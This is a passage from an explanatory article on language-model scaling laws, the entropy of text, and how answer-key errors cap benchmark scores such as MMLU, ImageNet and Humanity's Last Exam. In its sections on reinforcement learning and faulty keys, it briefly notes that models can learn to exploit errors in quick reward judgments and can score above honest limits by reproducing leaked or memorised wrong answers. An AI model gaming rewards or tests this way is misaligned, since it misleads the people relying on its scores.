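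In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that the fit was wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got an irreducible loss of 1.82, about four standard errors (0.03 each) above the old value.

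One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues, in the original fitting, mistakenly averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped too early. They confirmed this after seeing the reanalysis. Rounding also mattered. The unrounded β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 raises the third term by about 15 percent for a model trained on as much data as Chinchilla.

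| Fit | E | Reducible loss for Chinchilla | Total | Total with ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.69 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Reanalysis | 1.82 | 0.16 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two fits give total losses for Chinchilla within 3 percent of each other, but they differ on the lowest loss a model could reach. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model ten times larger than Chinchilla and trained on ten times the data. According to the best estimate in the reanalysis, no model of this kind could get that low.

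The reanalysis is more reliable because it fits the recovered data much better. It also implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their own formula implied about 70. But reading losses from a chart's colors is accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and the chart showed only part of the original data.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

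A small change in E greatly changes how much computation further progress requires. Suppose a company wants to reach a prediction loss of 1.85 nats by increasing parameters and data by the same factor. It would need about 18 times the computation used for Chinchilla according to the published formula, but about 6,500 times according to the reanalysis, which puts the minimum loss close to 1.85.

Better fitting alone doesn't remove this problem. Over the range of the experiments, a curve with a high floor and a steep approach can look almost the same as one with a lower floor and a gentler approach. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the Chinchilla formula that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The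 computation needed to reach a given loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

Some of that spread comes from the standard method's failure to find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These ranges are for predicted losses and costs, so they don't translate directly into a range for E, but they show that a good fit proves little about the region beyond the data.

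The formula itself may also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the losses of larger models poorly, even on the runs it was designed for, and that the errors grow with the gap in computation. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that raises the sum of the last two terms to a further power. On one set of runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate on the farthest predictions when fitted to the full set, but when they were fitted to a more limited selection, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the alternative's.

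### Why the constant may not be the entropy of text

Even a perfect fit would give an irreducible loss that depends on how it is measured, partly because of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens produces fewer of them, so each carries more information and E is higher for the same text. The two estimates of E correspond to 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character if tokens average four characters, and to 0.81 and 0.87 if they average three.

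E also depends on the choice of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, found that children's stories were easier for a language model to predict than fiction, and that modern poetry was harder. E is therefore an average over whatever mixture of text was used to estimate it. It is also an average over positions in each passage, including the opening words, where the model has almost no context.

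A slowly shrinking term can also look constant. Suppose part of the loss falls as D^(−0.02). Increasing the data a hundredfold, about the range in the Chinchilla experiments, reduces that part by only 9 percent. Most of it would be included in the fitted irreducible loss, E, although it would disappear with enough data. Similarly, if transformers, the type of neural network used in these experiments, can't learn some pattern at any size, the resulting loss becomes part of E, even though a different design might learn the pattern.

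These last two errors make E too high as an estimate of entropy, but a poor fit can make it too low, as the original Chinchilla value probably was for its own data.

### Predicting the slope from the text

Two recent theories try to explain why prediction loss falls as a power law in the amount of data. Both start from the statistics of language rather than the model's design.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more data lets a model make use of words further back. Words far apart are only weakly related, and a model can't learn a relationship until it stands out from chance. Suppose the strength of the relationship between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, chance fluctuations are about D^(−1/2). The two are equal when

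n = D^(1/(2c)),

which is the greatest distance the model can use. Suppose also that entropy approaches its limit as n^(−g) when the context gets longer. Substituting the greatest usable distance gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c)).

For example, if c were 1 and g were 0.3, ten times as much data would let the model use text from about three times as far back and would cut the excess loss by 29 percent.

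Cagnetta and colleagues measured g as 0.325 for a set of simple AI-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They trained two kinds of transformer on each and found that the loss fell at about the predicted rate. The formula has no adjustable numbers, so this agreement is more convincing than a fitted curve would be. However, they had to use trained models to measure g, since counting long sequences directly is impossible, and they tested only two fairly small collections of text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its range, which simpler models probably don't do.

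*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from the frequencies of words. Zipf's law states that the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In Shannon's figures for English, "the" makes up 7.1 percent of words and "of" 3.4 percent. Because so many words are rare, new ones keep appearing however much one reads. Heaps' law states that the number of different words in a text of t tokens grows roughly as t^b, with b less than 1.

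To connect words with entropy, Dębowski imagines a text in which every token states one fact from an endless list, such as "fact 412 is true." A coin toss settles each fact, which then never changes. A reader can't predict a fact the first time it appears but knows it from then on. The text's total entropy then includes a part that grows as t^b, besides any part that grows in proportion to its length. This is a weaker form of Hilberg's hypothesis, because it allows a positive entropy rate. The rate at which new facts appear falls as t^(b−1), and a model's excess loss can't fall faster than that.

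The proof holds only under its assumptions, and real text isn't a list of coin tosses. Dębowski leaves open why natural language should follow Hilberg's hypothesis. Experiments with a compression program put b at about 0.8 across many languages, so ten times as much data should cut the excess loss by at most 37 percent. The two Chinchilla fits imply larger cuts of 48 and 57 percent in the data term. The compression estimate of b may be wrong, or the Chinchilla estimates of E may be too high, which would make the remaining loss appear to fall faster.

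Neither theory predicts the entropy rate itself. They describe how quickly a model approaches the minimum, wherever it is.

### An attempt to explain one bit per character

Zhong and colleagues try to predict the entropy of text from how it divides into parts. A story has a few main episodes, each episode has a few events, and so on down to single words. They had language models split 925 Reddit stories into at most K meaningful chunks, then split each chunk again, until every chunk was either a single token or one that the models did not divide further.

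Zhong and colleagues compared the results with a model that divides the text at random. For example, there are 286 ways to divide ten tokens into four parts (K = 4) if some parts can be empty. Repeating this at every level gives a huge number of possible trees, and the entropy of the choice among them grows in proportion to the length of the text. For K = 4, the entropy is about 2.5 nats per token. When they used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to predict the stories, its average loss was 2.56 nats per token. That is about 1 bit per character, close to Shannon's estimate.

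The researchers chose K by comparing the sizes of the chunks, without using the prediction loss. The best value was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories written by people, 4 for fiction and 6 for poetry. In each case the predicted entropy was close to the measured loss, and the way they chose K did not force the two to agree.

The agreement may still be partly a coincidence. The random model counts ways to divide a text and leaves out the choice of words, although many different texts can be divided the same way. It also gives the same entropy per token for every tokenizer. If tokens were twice as long, the measured loss per token would roughly double, but the prediction for K = 4 would stay at 2.5 nats.

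Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and they present the divisions as a major component of entropy, not a full account. The evidence supports this cautious claim over the stronger one in Zhong's conference poster abstract, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, which says the theory explains the entropy of English "from first principles."

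### Using entropy estimates in training

If developers knew the entropy of their training data, they would know when to stop training. Badger and Neligeorge designed a model to estimate it with less compute. One part reads an entire passage and passes a short summary to a second part, which predicts the passage's tokens one at a time. The summary contains information about tokens the second part has yet to predict, so its size in bits has to be included in the estimate.

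On full-length passages, after about 33 billion tokens of training, the second part's loss was 2.30 nats per token and the summary added 0.35, for a total of 2.64. An ordinary model using similar compute reached 2.55. The new design's loss was falling faster, and Badger and Neligeorge projected that it would overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens. They used models with only 75 to 250 million parameters, so their estimates are loose upper bounds on the entropy.

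They also present a proof that pushing a model's loss on its training data below the entropy of that data must raise its loss on new text by at least as much. The proof depends on an inequality that holds for a model chosen without seeing the data, so it doesn't cover a trained model, which can memorize. For example, a model could give half its probability to an exact copy of the training text and divide the other half according to the true probabilities of English. It could then encode the whole training text in 1 bit, and any new text would take only 1 bit more in total than it would under the true probabilities.

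Entropy estimates may still be useful in practice. Badger and Neligeorge trained a model with 75 million parameters on many passes over only 50 million tokens, which normally leads to heavy memorization. Training it toward an estimated entropy for each token, instead of toward zero loss, gave better predictions on new text. They have not yet shown the same benefit with a large model and plentiful data.

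### How close models are to the floor

The two Chinchilla fits imply that 8 to 13 percent of Chinchilla's prediction loss was reducible. The same formulas give 4 to 7 percent for a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of the largest Llama 3.1 model. These percentages depend on the formulas holding at sizes far beyond the original experiments, and on the newer model using the same kind of text and tokens as Chinchilla.

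Measured losses are hard to compare with those figures. Llama's 0.54 bits per character on the Pile is below the 0.61 to 0.66 bits that the Chinchilla estimates imply at four characters per token. The Pile contains different text from the data behind those estimates, so this doesn't prove either estimate wrong, but neither can serve as a floor for text in general. Companies also rarely publish the prediction losses of their leading models.

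For a fixed collection of text and a fixed context length, the best models are probably close to the minimum possible loss. With longer context, the minimum is lower, but nobody knows by how much. If Hilberg was right that the entropy rate is zero, a model that could use an unlimited amount of text could in principle eliminate all of the remaining loss.

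## Whether a floor on prediction loss limits capability

A language model's prediction loss flattens as it approaches the entropy of text, and some researchers expect the model's abilities to flatten too. They reason that training minimizes prediction loss, that the loss has a floor, and that ability depends on the loss.

The first step is true only of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large collection of text. Later stages often train it to complete tasks. The second step is well supported, although nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The third step is the weakest. Even if ability depended entirely on the loss, a floor would imply only that ability has a maximum, which could be far above any human's.

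### Arguments from the shape of the curve

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, make a similar argument, but they expect further progress to require impractical amounts of resources rather than to stop. In many scaling laws, loss falls as a small power of the resources used, with an exponent typically between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. They favor a theory in which the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of independent dimensions in the data. They estimate around 100 dimensions for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, so halving the loss would take about 34 million times the resources.

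They add that a floor makes the problem worse, because total loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor. But this counts the randomness of text as the model's error. Reducible loss, which excludes that randomness, is a better measure of what remains, and by the original Chinchilla formula, 100 times the computation halves it. That is still a large increase in computation, so their concern still applies, though less strongly.

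In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight also reasoned from loss to ability but reached a more optimistic conclusion. Three models' scores on BigBench, a large collection of language tasks, seemed to rise faster once reducible loss fell below about 0.5 nats. Extending the curve to a reducible loss near zero gave a score above 90 percent, compared with about 80 percent for people. As dynomight repeatedly warned, three points can't establish a curve, but the example shows that a floor on loss is compatible with very high ability.

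### A small change in loss and a large change in ability

Average loss gives every token equal weight, although a few tokens can decide whether a piece of work succeeds. Suppose ten of the 10,000 tokens in a proof are decisive steps, such as choosing which theorem to apply. Two models predict the other tokens equally well, but the newer one is much better at the decisive steps.

| | Older model | Newer model |
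|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token at each decisive step | 10% | 99% |
| Contribution of these steps to average loss (nats per token) | 0.00230 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of getting all ten steps right | 1 in 10 billion | 90% |

The newer model usually completes the proof, which the older one practically never does, but its average loss is only 0.0023 nats per token lower. That difference is about 0.1 percent of Chinchilla's total loss and 1 percent of its reducible loss, too little to notice on a typical chart.

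Errors matter less in real proofs, because a model can often continue in more than one way and can go back to correct a mistake. A model can also lower its average loss by getting better at predicting advertisements, without getting better at mathematics. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes forecasts based on average loss alone for having "high bias." Its method instead predicts a model's future task scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens.

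### How task scores follow prediction loss

Models trained on the same text usually have similar abilities when their losses are equal. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between loss on one collection of text and loss on other collections and on tasks depended mainly on the pretraining data. Changing the model size, the tokenizer or even the architecture, from a transformer to a very different design called Mamba, made little difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and relies on it to draw conclusions from small models.

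A model's score on a particular task is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Measuring loss on different text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task. The share of predictable tasks could differ for other models and benchmarks.

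Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out the loss and predicting scores directly from training computation C:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues adjusted accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The formula puts no floor on a model's error rate. If a certain increase in computation raises accuracy from 50 to 71 percent, repeating it gives 84 percent and then 92. But they assumed that perfect accuracy was possible, setting aside errors in answer keys, so the formula's accurate predictions don't prove that models can reach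 it.

Models can also have the same loss and different abilities. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in how strongly training keeps their parameters small. In three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested what happens at the floor in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate its entropy, which is the lowest possible loss, exactly. They trained models until the loss had almost reached that minimum, then kept training. Accuracy on related tasks continued to rise after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. A simple classifier also learned the tasks better from the trained models' internal states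 than from a lookup table of the exact probabilities, which predicts the text as well as possible.

This is the most direct evidence against the third step of the argument, but the text was artificial, the largest model had only 730 million parameters, and the tasks tested how useful a model was as a starting point for further training. Nobody has done the same experiment with ordinary text, because its entropy is unknown.

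### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Models learn mostly from human writing, but pretraining still favors some abilities that the writers did not have, because text records results that took a great deal of work to obtain. A chemist may spend weeks making a compound and measuring its melting point, then write "143 °C" in a paper. A model predicting that sentence has to find the number immediately or spread its probability over many values. If it gives 500 values equal probability, its loss on the correct one is ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. A model that could calculate melting points from chemical structures would avoid most of that loss.

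A predictor can work out more when it has seen more of the document. If a paper hasn't yet described a compound, even a perfect predictor can't calculate the compound's melting point, and that uncertainty is part of the floor.

A finite model may also never learn to do the calculation. It has limited computation for each token, and melting points are rare in its training data, so it can usually lower its average loss more by improving on common kinds of text. Human ability is not a ceiling in principle, but we can infer little from this about which superhuman abilities training will produce.

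A good predictor also does not automatically show its full ability. When a model continues the record of a game between two weak chess players, the most accurate continuation is a series of weak moves. Getting strong moves from the same model takes a different prompt or further training.

### The number of tokens needed to tell a model from a person

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to translate prediction loss into a measure closer to ability. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, estimates how much text a judge would need to tell whether a model or a person wrote it.

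If the floor is the true entropy of text, reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's predictions. This divergence also measures how quickly evidence builds up. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probability that a person would write each token and the probability that the model would. After every token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two. On human text, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the reducible loss per token. Starting from even odds, the typical result is

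odds = exp(reducible loss × number of tokens).

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token. At that loss, 20 tokens give odds of e⁵, or about 150 to 1, so an ideal judge could tell from a single sentence whether a person or the model wrote it.

Halving the reducible loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs to tell the model from a human. For Chinchilla, a 6 percent drop in total loss would halve the reducible loss, so the model would pass for human over twice the length of text. As the loss approaches the floor, that length grows without limit.

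People are much worse at this than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a human expert needs more tokens than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown" factor. If the factor is 50, the expert needs 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, where the ideal judge needs 20 tokens.

The method then assumes that a model must be at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell their work apart. The reverse isn't true, because a program can play Go superbly with moves no person would choose. The method therefore gives only an upper limit on the computation needed to match human experts. Other kinds of training could match them with much less.

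The forecast uses averaged guesses by Epoch staff, which ranged from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text a model would need to sustain. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 53 and 21,000. An ideal judge needs 2.2 nats of evidence to be 90 percent sure, so a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 needs about 53 × 2.2, or 117 nats. Spread over 21,000 tokens, that is a reducible loss of 0.0056 nats per token, about 1/45 of Chinchilla's.

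Reaching that loss would take roughly 50 billion times Chinchilla's computation according to the published Chinchilla formula, but roughly 150 million times with the values from Epoch's 2024 reanalysis. A modest revision to the scaling law changes the forecast by a factor of about 300.

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant but questioned several assumptions. The mathematics assumes that any sufficiently long sample of text reflects the long-run statistics of language, which may not hold for texts that report new discoveries. Judges who knew they were slow to draw conclusions could correct for it, and a more realistic judge would sometimes misread the evidence. A model's text might also be almost perfect but occasionally reveal its source. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the required length was largely a guess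 and that the scaling law came from one type of model and one dataset.

Sempere's point about giveaways matters because developers measure loss on human text, while the judge may be reading text the model wrote. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a nonsense word a probability of 0.1 percent at every step. On human text this adds only 0.001 nats per token, and the formula implies that an ideal judge would need about 4,600 tokens to reach odds of 99 to 1. But in the model's own text, the nonsense word appears after about 1,000 tokens on average, and the judge can then immediately tell that a model wrote it.

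### Errors that build up in long outputs

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. A small mistake makes the context less like the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this by comparing a model's uncertainty about its own text with its prediction loss on human text. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. The study tested models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The models' uncertainty rose as they generated more text, although human text stayed about equally predictable throughout.

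A model ten times as large had a gap only 11 percent smaller for prose, but 50 percent smaller for code. The gap was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas explain the difference. In their simplified theory, a model goes off track when it generates something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^a, the chance of this falls as

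m^(1/a − 1),

where m is the number of training examples. In prose a is about 1, as in Zipf's law, so the chance hardly falls at all. In code a is about 1.5, and 1,000 times as much data makes the chance ten times smaller. The theory fits the measurements fairly well, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

Finished chatbots write long, coherent answers anyway. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered its uncertainty but raised its prediction loss on human text. The tuned models' writing was steadier but less varied. The researchers also proved that it is possible in theory to stabilize a model without raising its loss, but their procedure is too slow to use.

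### Different ceilings for different tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each task has its own ceiling and that scaling alone will eventually reach a plateau. If X is the request and Y is the desired output, the ceiling is

1 − H(Y given X) / H(Y),

the share of the output's entropy that the request resolves. If the possible outputs have 10 bits of entropy and the request leaves 1 bit unresolved, the ceiling is 90 percent.

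Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as a patient's test results or the rest of a company's code. The second comes from matters of taste, which have no settled answer. The ceiling is 100 percent for a proof or a fully specified program and lower for a short story.

As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the top models now score about the same. The best scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but strict graders or shortcomings shared by current models could produce the same pattern.

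The ceiling is also a poor measure of success in creative work. Two good stories written for the same prompt may have almost no sentences in common. Majumdar allows for such variation in code by counting any program that passes the tests as correct. Similarly, counting any good story as a success would raise the ceiling for stories considerably.

The theory is more useful for explaining how to reduce errors. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000. Tests can catch many errors in code before later steps build on them. Checking a poem line by line helps less, because its quality depends on the whole.

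### Training on success instead of prediction

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in its successful attempts more likely. The aim is a high success rate, which can reach 100 percent even when the wording of a good answer is unpredictable.

Suppose a theorem has ten equally good proofs, and mathematicians choose among them at random. A perfect predictor gives each proof a probability of 10 percent, so its loss on the choice is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A model trained to succeed can write the same proof every time, which always solves the problem even though it poorly predicts which proof a mathematician will choose.

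Like instruction tuning, this kind of training also weakens the link between pretraining and ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on instructions and human preferences can change task scores substantially without changing pretraining computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels," because it mixes up the task a system is trained on with what the system can do.

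Tools help in a different way, by adding information. No model can reliably state tomorrow's train times from memory if the timetable has changed, but a model with a search tool can look them up. In Majumdar's terms, the tool supplies the part of the missing context that someone could have provided.

Reinforcement learning is also limited, because it needs some successes to learn from. The older model in the proof example would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Rewarding each correct step would help, since the model gets a single step right 10 percent of the time. A tiny improvement in pretraining loss can matter a great deal if it makes the first successes common enough to learn from.

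Training on success also requires a reliable way to recognize it. Software can quickly check a formal proof or run a program's tests. Finding out whether a business plan works may take years, and a model trained on quicker judgments can learn to exploit the errors in them.

Making repeated attempts also helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. On two coding benchmarks, where tests identify correct answers, Krajewski and colleagues found that the success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and rose faster for models trained with more computation.

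Some problems with a definite answer also take more computation than anyone has, and some experiments can't be sped up. These limits don't come from the entropy of text.

The floor does limit tasks that consist of prediction. A compression program built on a language model can't shrink text below its entropy on average. If the available information leaves an event uncertain, training a model on successful forecasts won't remove the uncertainty. For proofs, programs and most other work, the floor limits how well a model can guess what a particular person would have written, which users seldom need.

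## Wrong answer keys and the best possible benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. The best honest score can be below 100 percent because the questions don't contain enough information to settle the answers, or because the key is wrong. Missing information limits any model that sees only the question, while a wrong key is a fault in the test that people can fix. Audits have found faults in anywhere from 0.15 to 42 percent of a benchmark's items.

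### When the question doesn't settle the answer

Like the bent coin, a classification task has a lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error. Suppose a bank's form records only age and income, and 1,000 applicants give identical answers. Of these, 900 repay their loans and 100 default. A classifier that always predicts repayment is right 90 percent of the time. One that predicts repayment for a random 90 percent of applicants is right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of the time. No rule based only on this form can beat 90 percent for these applicants, so the Bayes error for them is 10 percent.

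If η is the probability of class A for a given input, then

Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η),

where the average runs over all inputs. More information can lower it. Suppose the bank adds a question about missed payments. Among the 850 applicants who report none, 840 repay, and among the other 150 only 60 do. Answering A for the first group and B for the second is right 930 times, so the Bayes error falls from 10 to 7 percent.

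### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Label noise needs no uncertainty in the question. The capital of Australia is Canberra, and a key that gives Sydney is simply wrong. If a share e of the key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 1 − e. For any other model,

score = a(1 − e) + me,

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and m is the share of wrong entries that it matches.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to virology, was for years the standard exam for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5 percent of its questions are faulty. If the answer key were wrong for all of those questions, three hypothetical models would score as follows.

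| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Wrong entries matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Good solver | 97% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Good solver that has memorized half the wrong entries | 97% | 50% | 93.9% |

The third model scores higher than the perfect solver. A model can score above 1 − e only by reproducing errors in the key. The test may have been in its training data, or the model may have picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key. It can also match a few wrong entries by luck on multiple-choice questions, but luck is unlikely to explain a match when the answer is a long number. If the right answer is 48,213 and the key has 48,231, a model that gives 48,231 has almost certainly been exposed to the key.

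Leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU by the time *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) appeared. If faulty questions limit the best possible score to about 93.5 percent, a model at 91 percent had about 2.5 points left to gain, not 9. This estimate is rough, because some faulty questions are only unclear or have two right answers, and a good solver will match the key on some of those.

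### Audits of older benchmarks

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to pick out the suspicious ones. For each of ten datasets, a model predicted the label of every item. The software estimated how often people confuse each pair of classes, then flagged the items where the model most strongly preferred a different label. Five online workers looked at each flagged item, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported the original label. (For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample.)

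| Dataset | Items flagged | Errors confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

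The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3 percent, which is a minimum because nobody had checked the unflagged items. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review about 1,900 ImageNet images, half of them unflagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 seconds for the workers, and found problems in 16 percent of the unflagged images. Since 89 percent of ImageNet was unflagged, this raised its estimated error rate from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent.

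More than half of those extra problems were images of two things, such as a desk and a lamp, where the original label was right but so was another. If only plainly wrong labels are counted, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9 percent.

ImageNet has so many of these problems partly because of how its makers collected the labels. They showed people a photograph with one proposed label and asked whether it fitted. Someone who sees a desk and a lamp will agree to "desk" without being asked about the lamp. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a better procedure, in which annotators saw several candidate labels for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and chose one for each object.

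*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports a larger effort to relabel the test images, which removed more than half of the mistakes. Judged by the new labels, some recent models were more accurate than the original labels.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. It found that about 12 percent of the original labels are incorrect and that a third of the images have more than one correct label. A perfect classifier would therefore score at most about 88 percent on the original key. It would lose up to 17 more points if each image in that third had two correct labels and the classifier picked one at random. A model can avoid this second loss by learning which object the annotators usually named, but that has little to do with recognizing what is in an image.

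Volkov and colleagues' new labels raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percent, but raised those of general-purpose multimodal language models by 5 to 6 percent. The ImageNet-trained models probably gained less because they had learned the original annotators' habits from training labels collected in the same way. But language models also helped with the relabeling, which could favor similar models.

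Northcutt and colleagues had found a more extreme case of this. On 1,428 mislabeled images, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 when scored against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. But part of this reversal comes from how they chose the images. ResNet-50 had flagged them, and they kept an image only if workers preferred the label ResNet-50 suggested, which favored ResNet-50 and the similar but smaller ResNet-18. Over the whole test, fixing the errors hardly changed the rankings.

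Rankings can change more on small subsets. In MMLU's virology questions, which have the most errors, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first after the faulty questions were removed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* also reports that GPT-4 fell from 91 to 43 percent on human sexuality after the same cleaning. This is hard to believe because, even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question, at least 84 percent of the questions would have to be faulty to produce such a drop.

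Errors in an answer key can also hide real failures, because when the best models reach 95 percent on an easy test, people tend to assume that the last 5 percent is bad questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption by cleaning questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to make "platinum" versions. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary-school word problems whose answers were not in doubt.

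### Harder exams

As the old tests became too easy for models, researchers wrote harder ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. The best model at the time scored 8 percent.

Hard exams tend to have more errors in their answer keys, because experts make more mistakes on hard questions and fewer people can catch them. Selecting questions that models fail makes this worse. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and a question with a wrong key nearly always passes such a filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5 to 21 percent.

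Outside reviewers found many problems in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 questions as written and repaired another 1,143, which left more than a quarter of the exam unresolved. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on the full exam with tools. Unless the model reproduced some of the answer key's errors, at most 25.8 percent of the key's answers are wrong. It could have reproduced some, since the exam is public and a model with a search tool might find discussions of its questions.

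In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, measured scores of 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond without tools. Both scored 78 percent on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra only 50 percent. Little can be learned from these scores about what the cleaning achieved, because they aren't comparable with the company's earlier scores on the full exam. According to its methodology, those earlier tests used only the exam's 2,158 text questions, while Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

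Open-ended exams add another source of error because a judge, usually a language model, has to decide whether an answer means the same as the key, such as whether "√2/2" equals "1/√2". On one competition-mathematics benchmark, human checkers reviewed the clean questions on which two judge models disagreed and found that the benchmark's usual judge was wrong on 96 percent of them.

### Faults in coding tests

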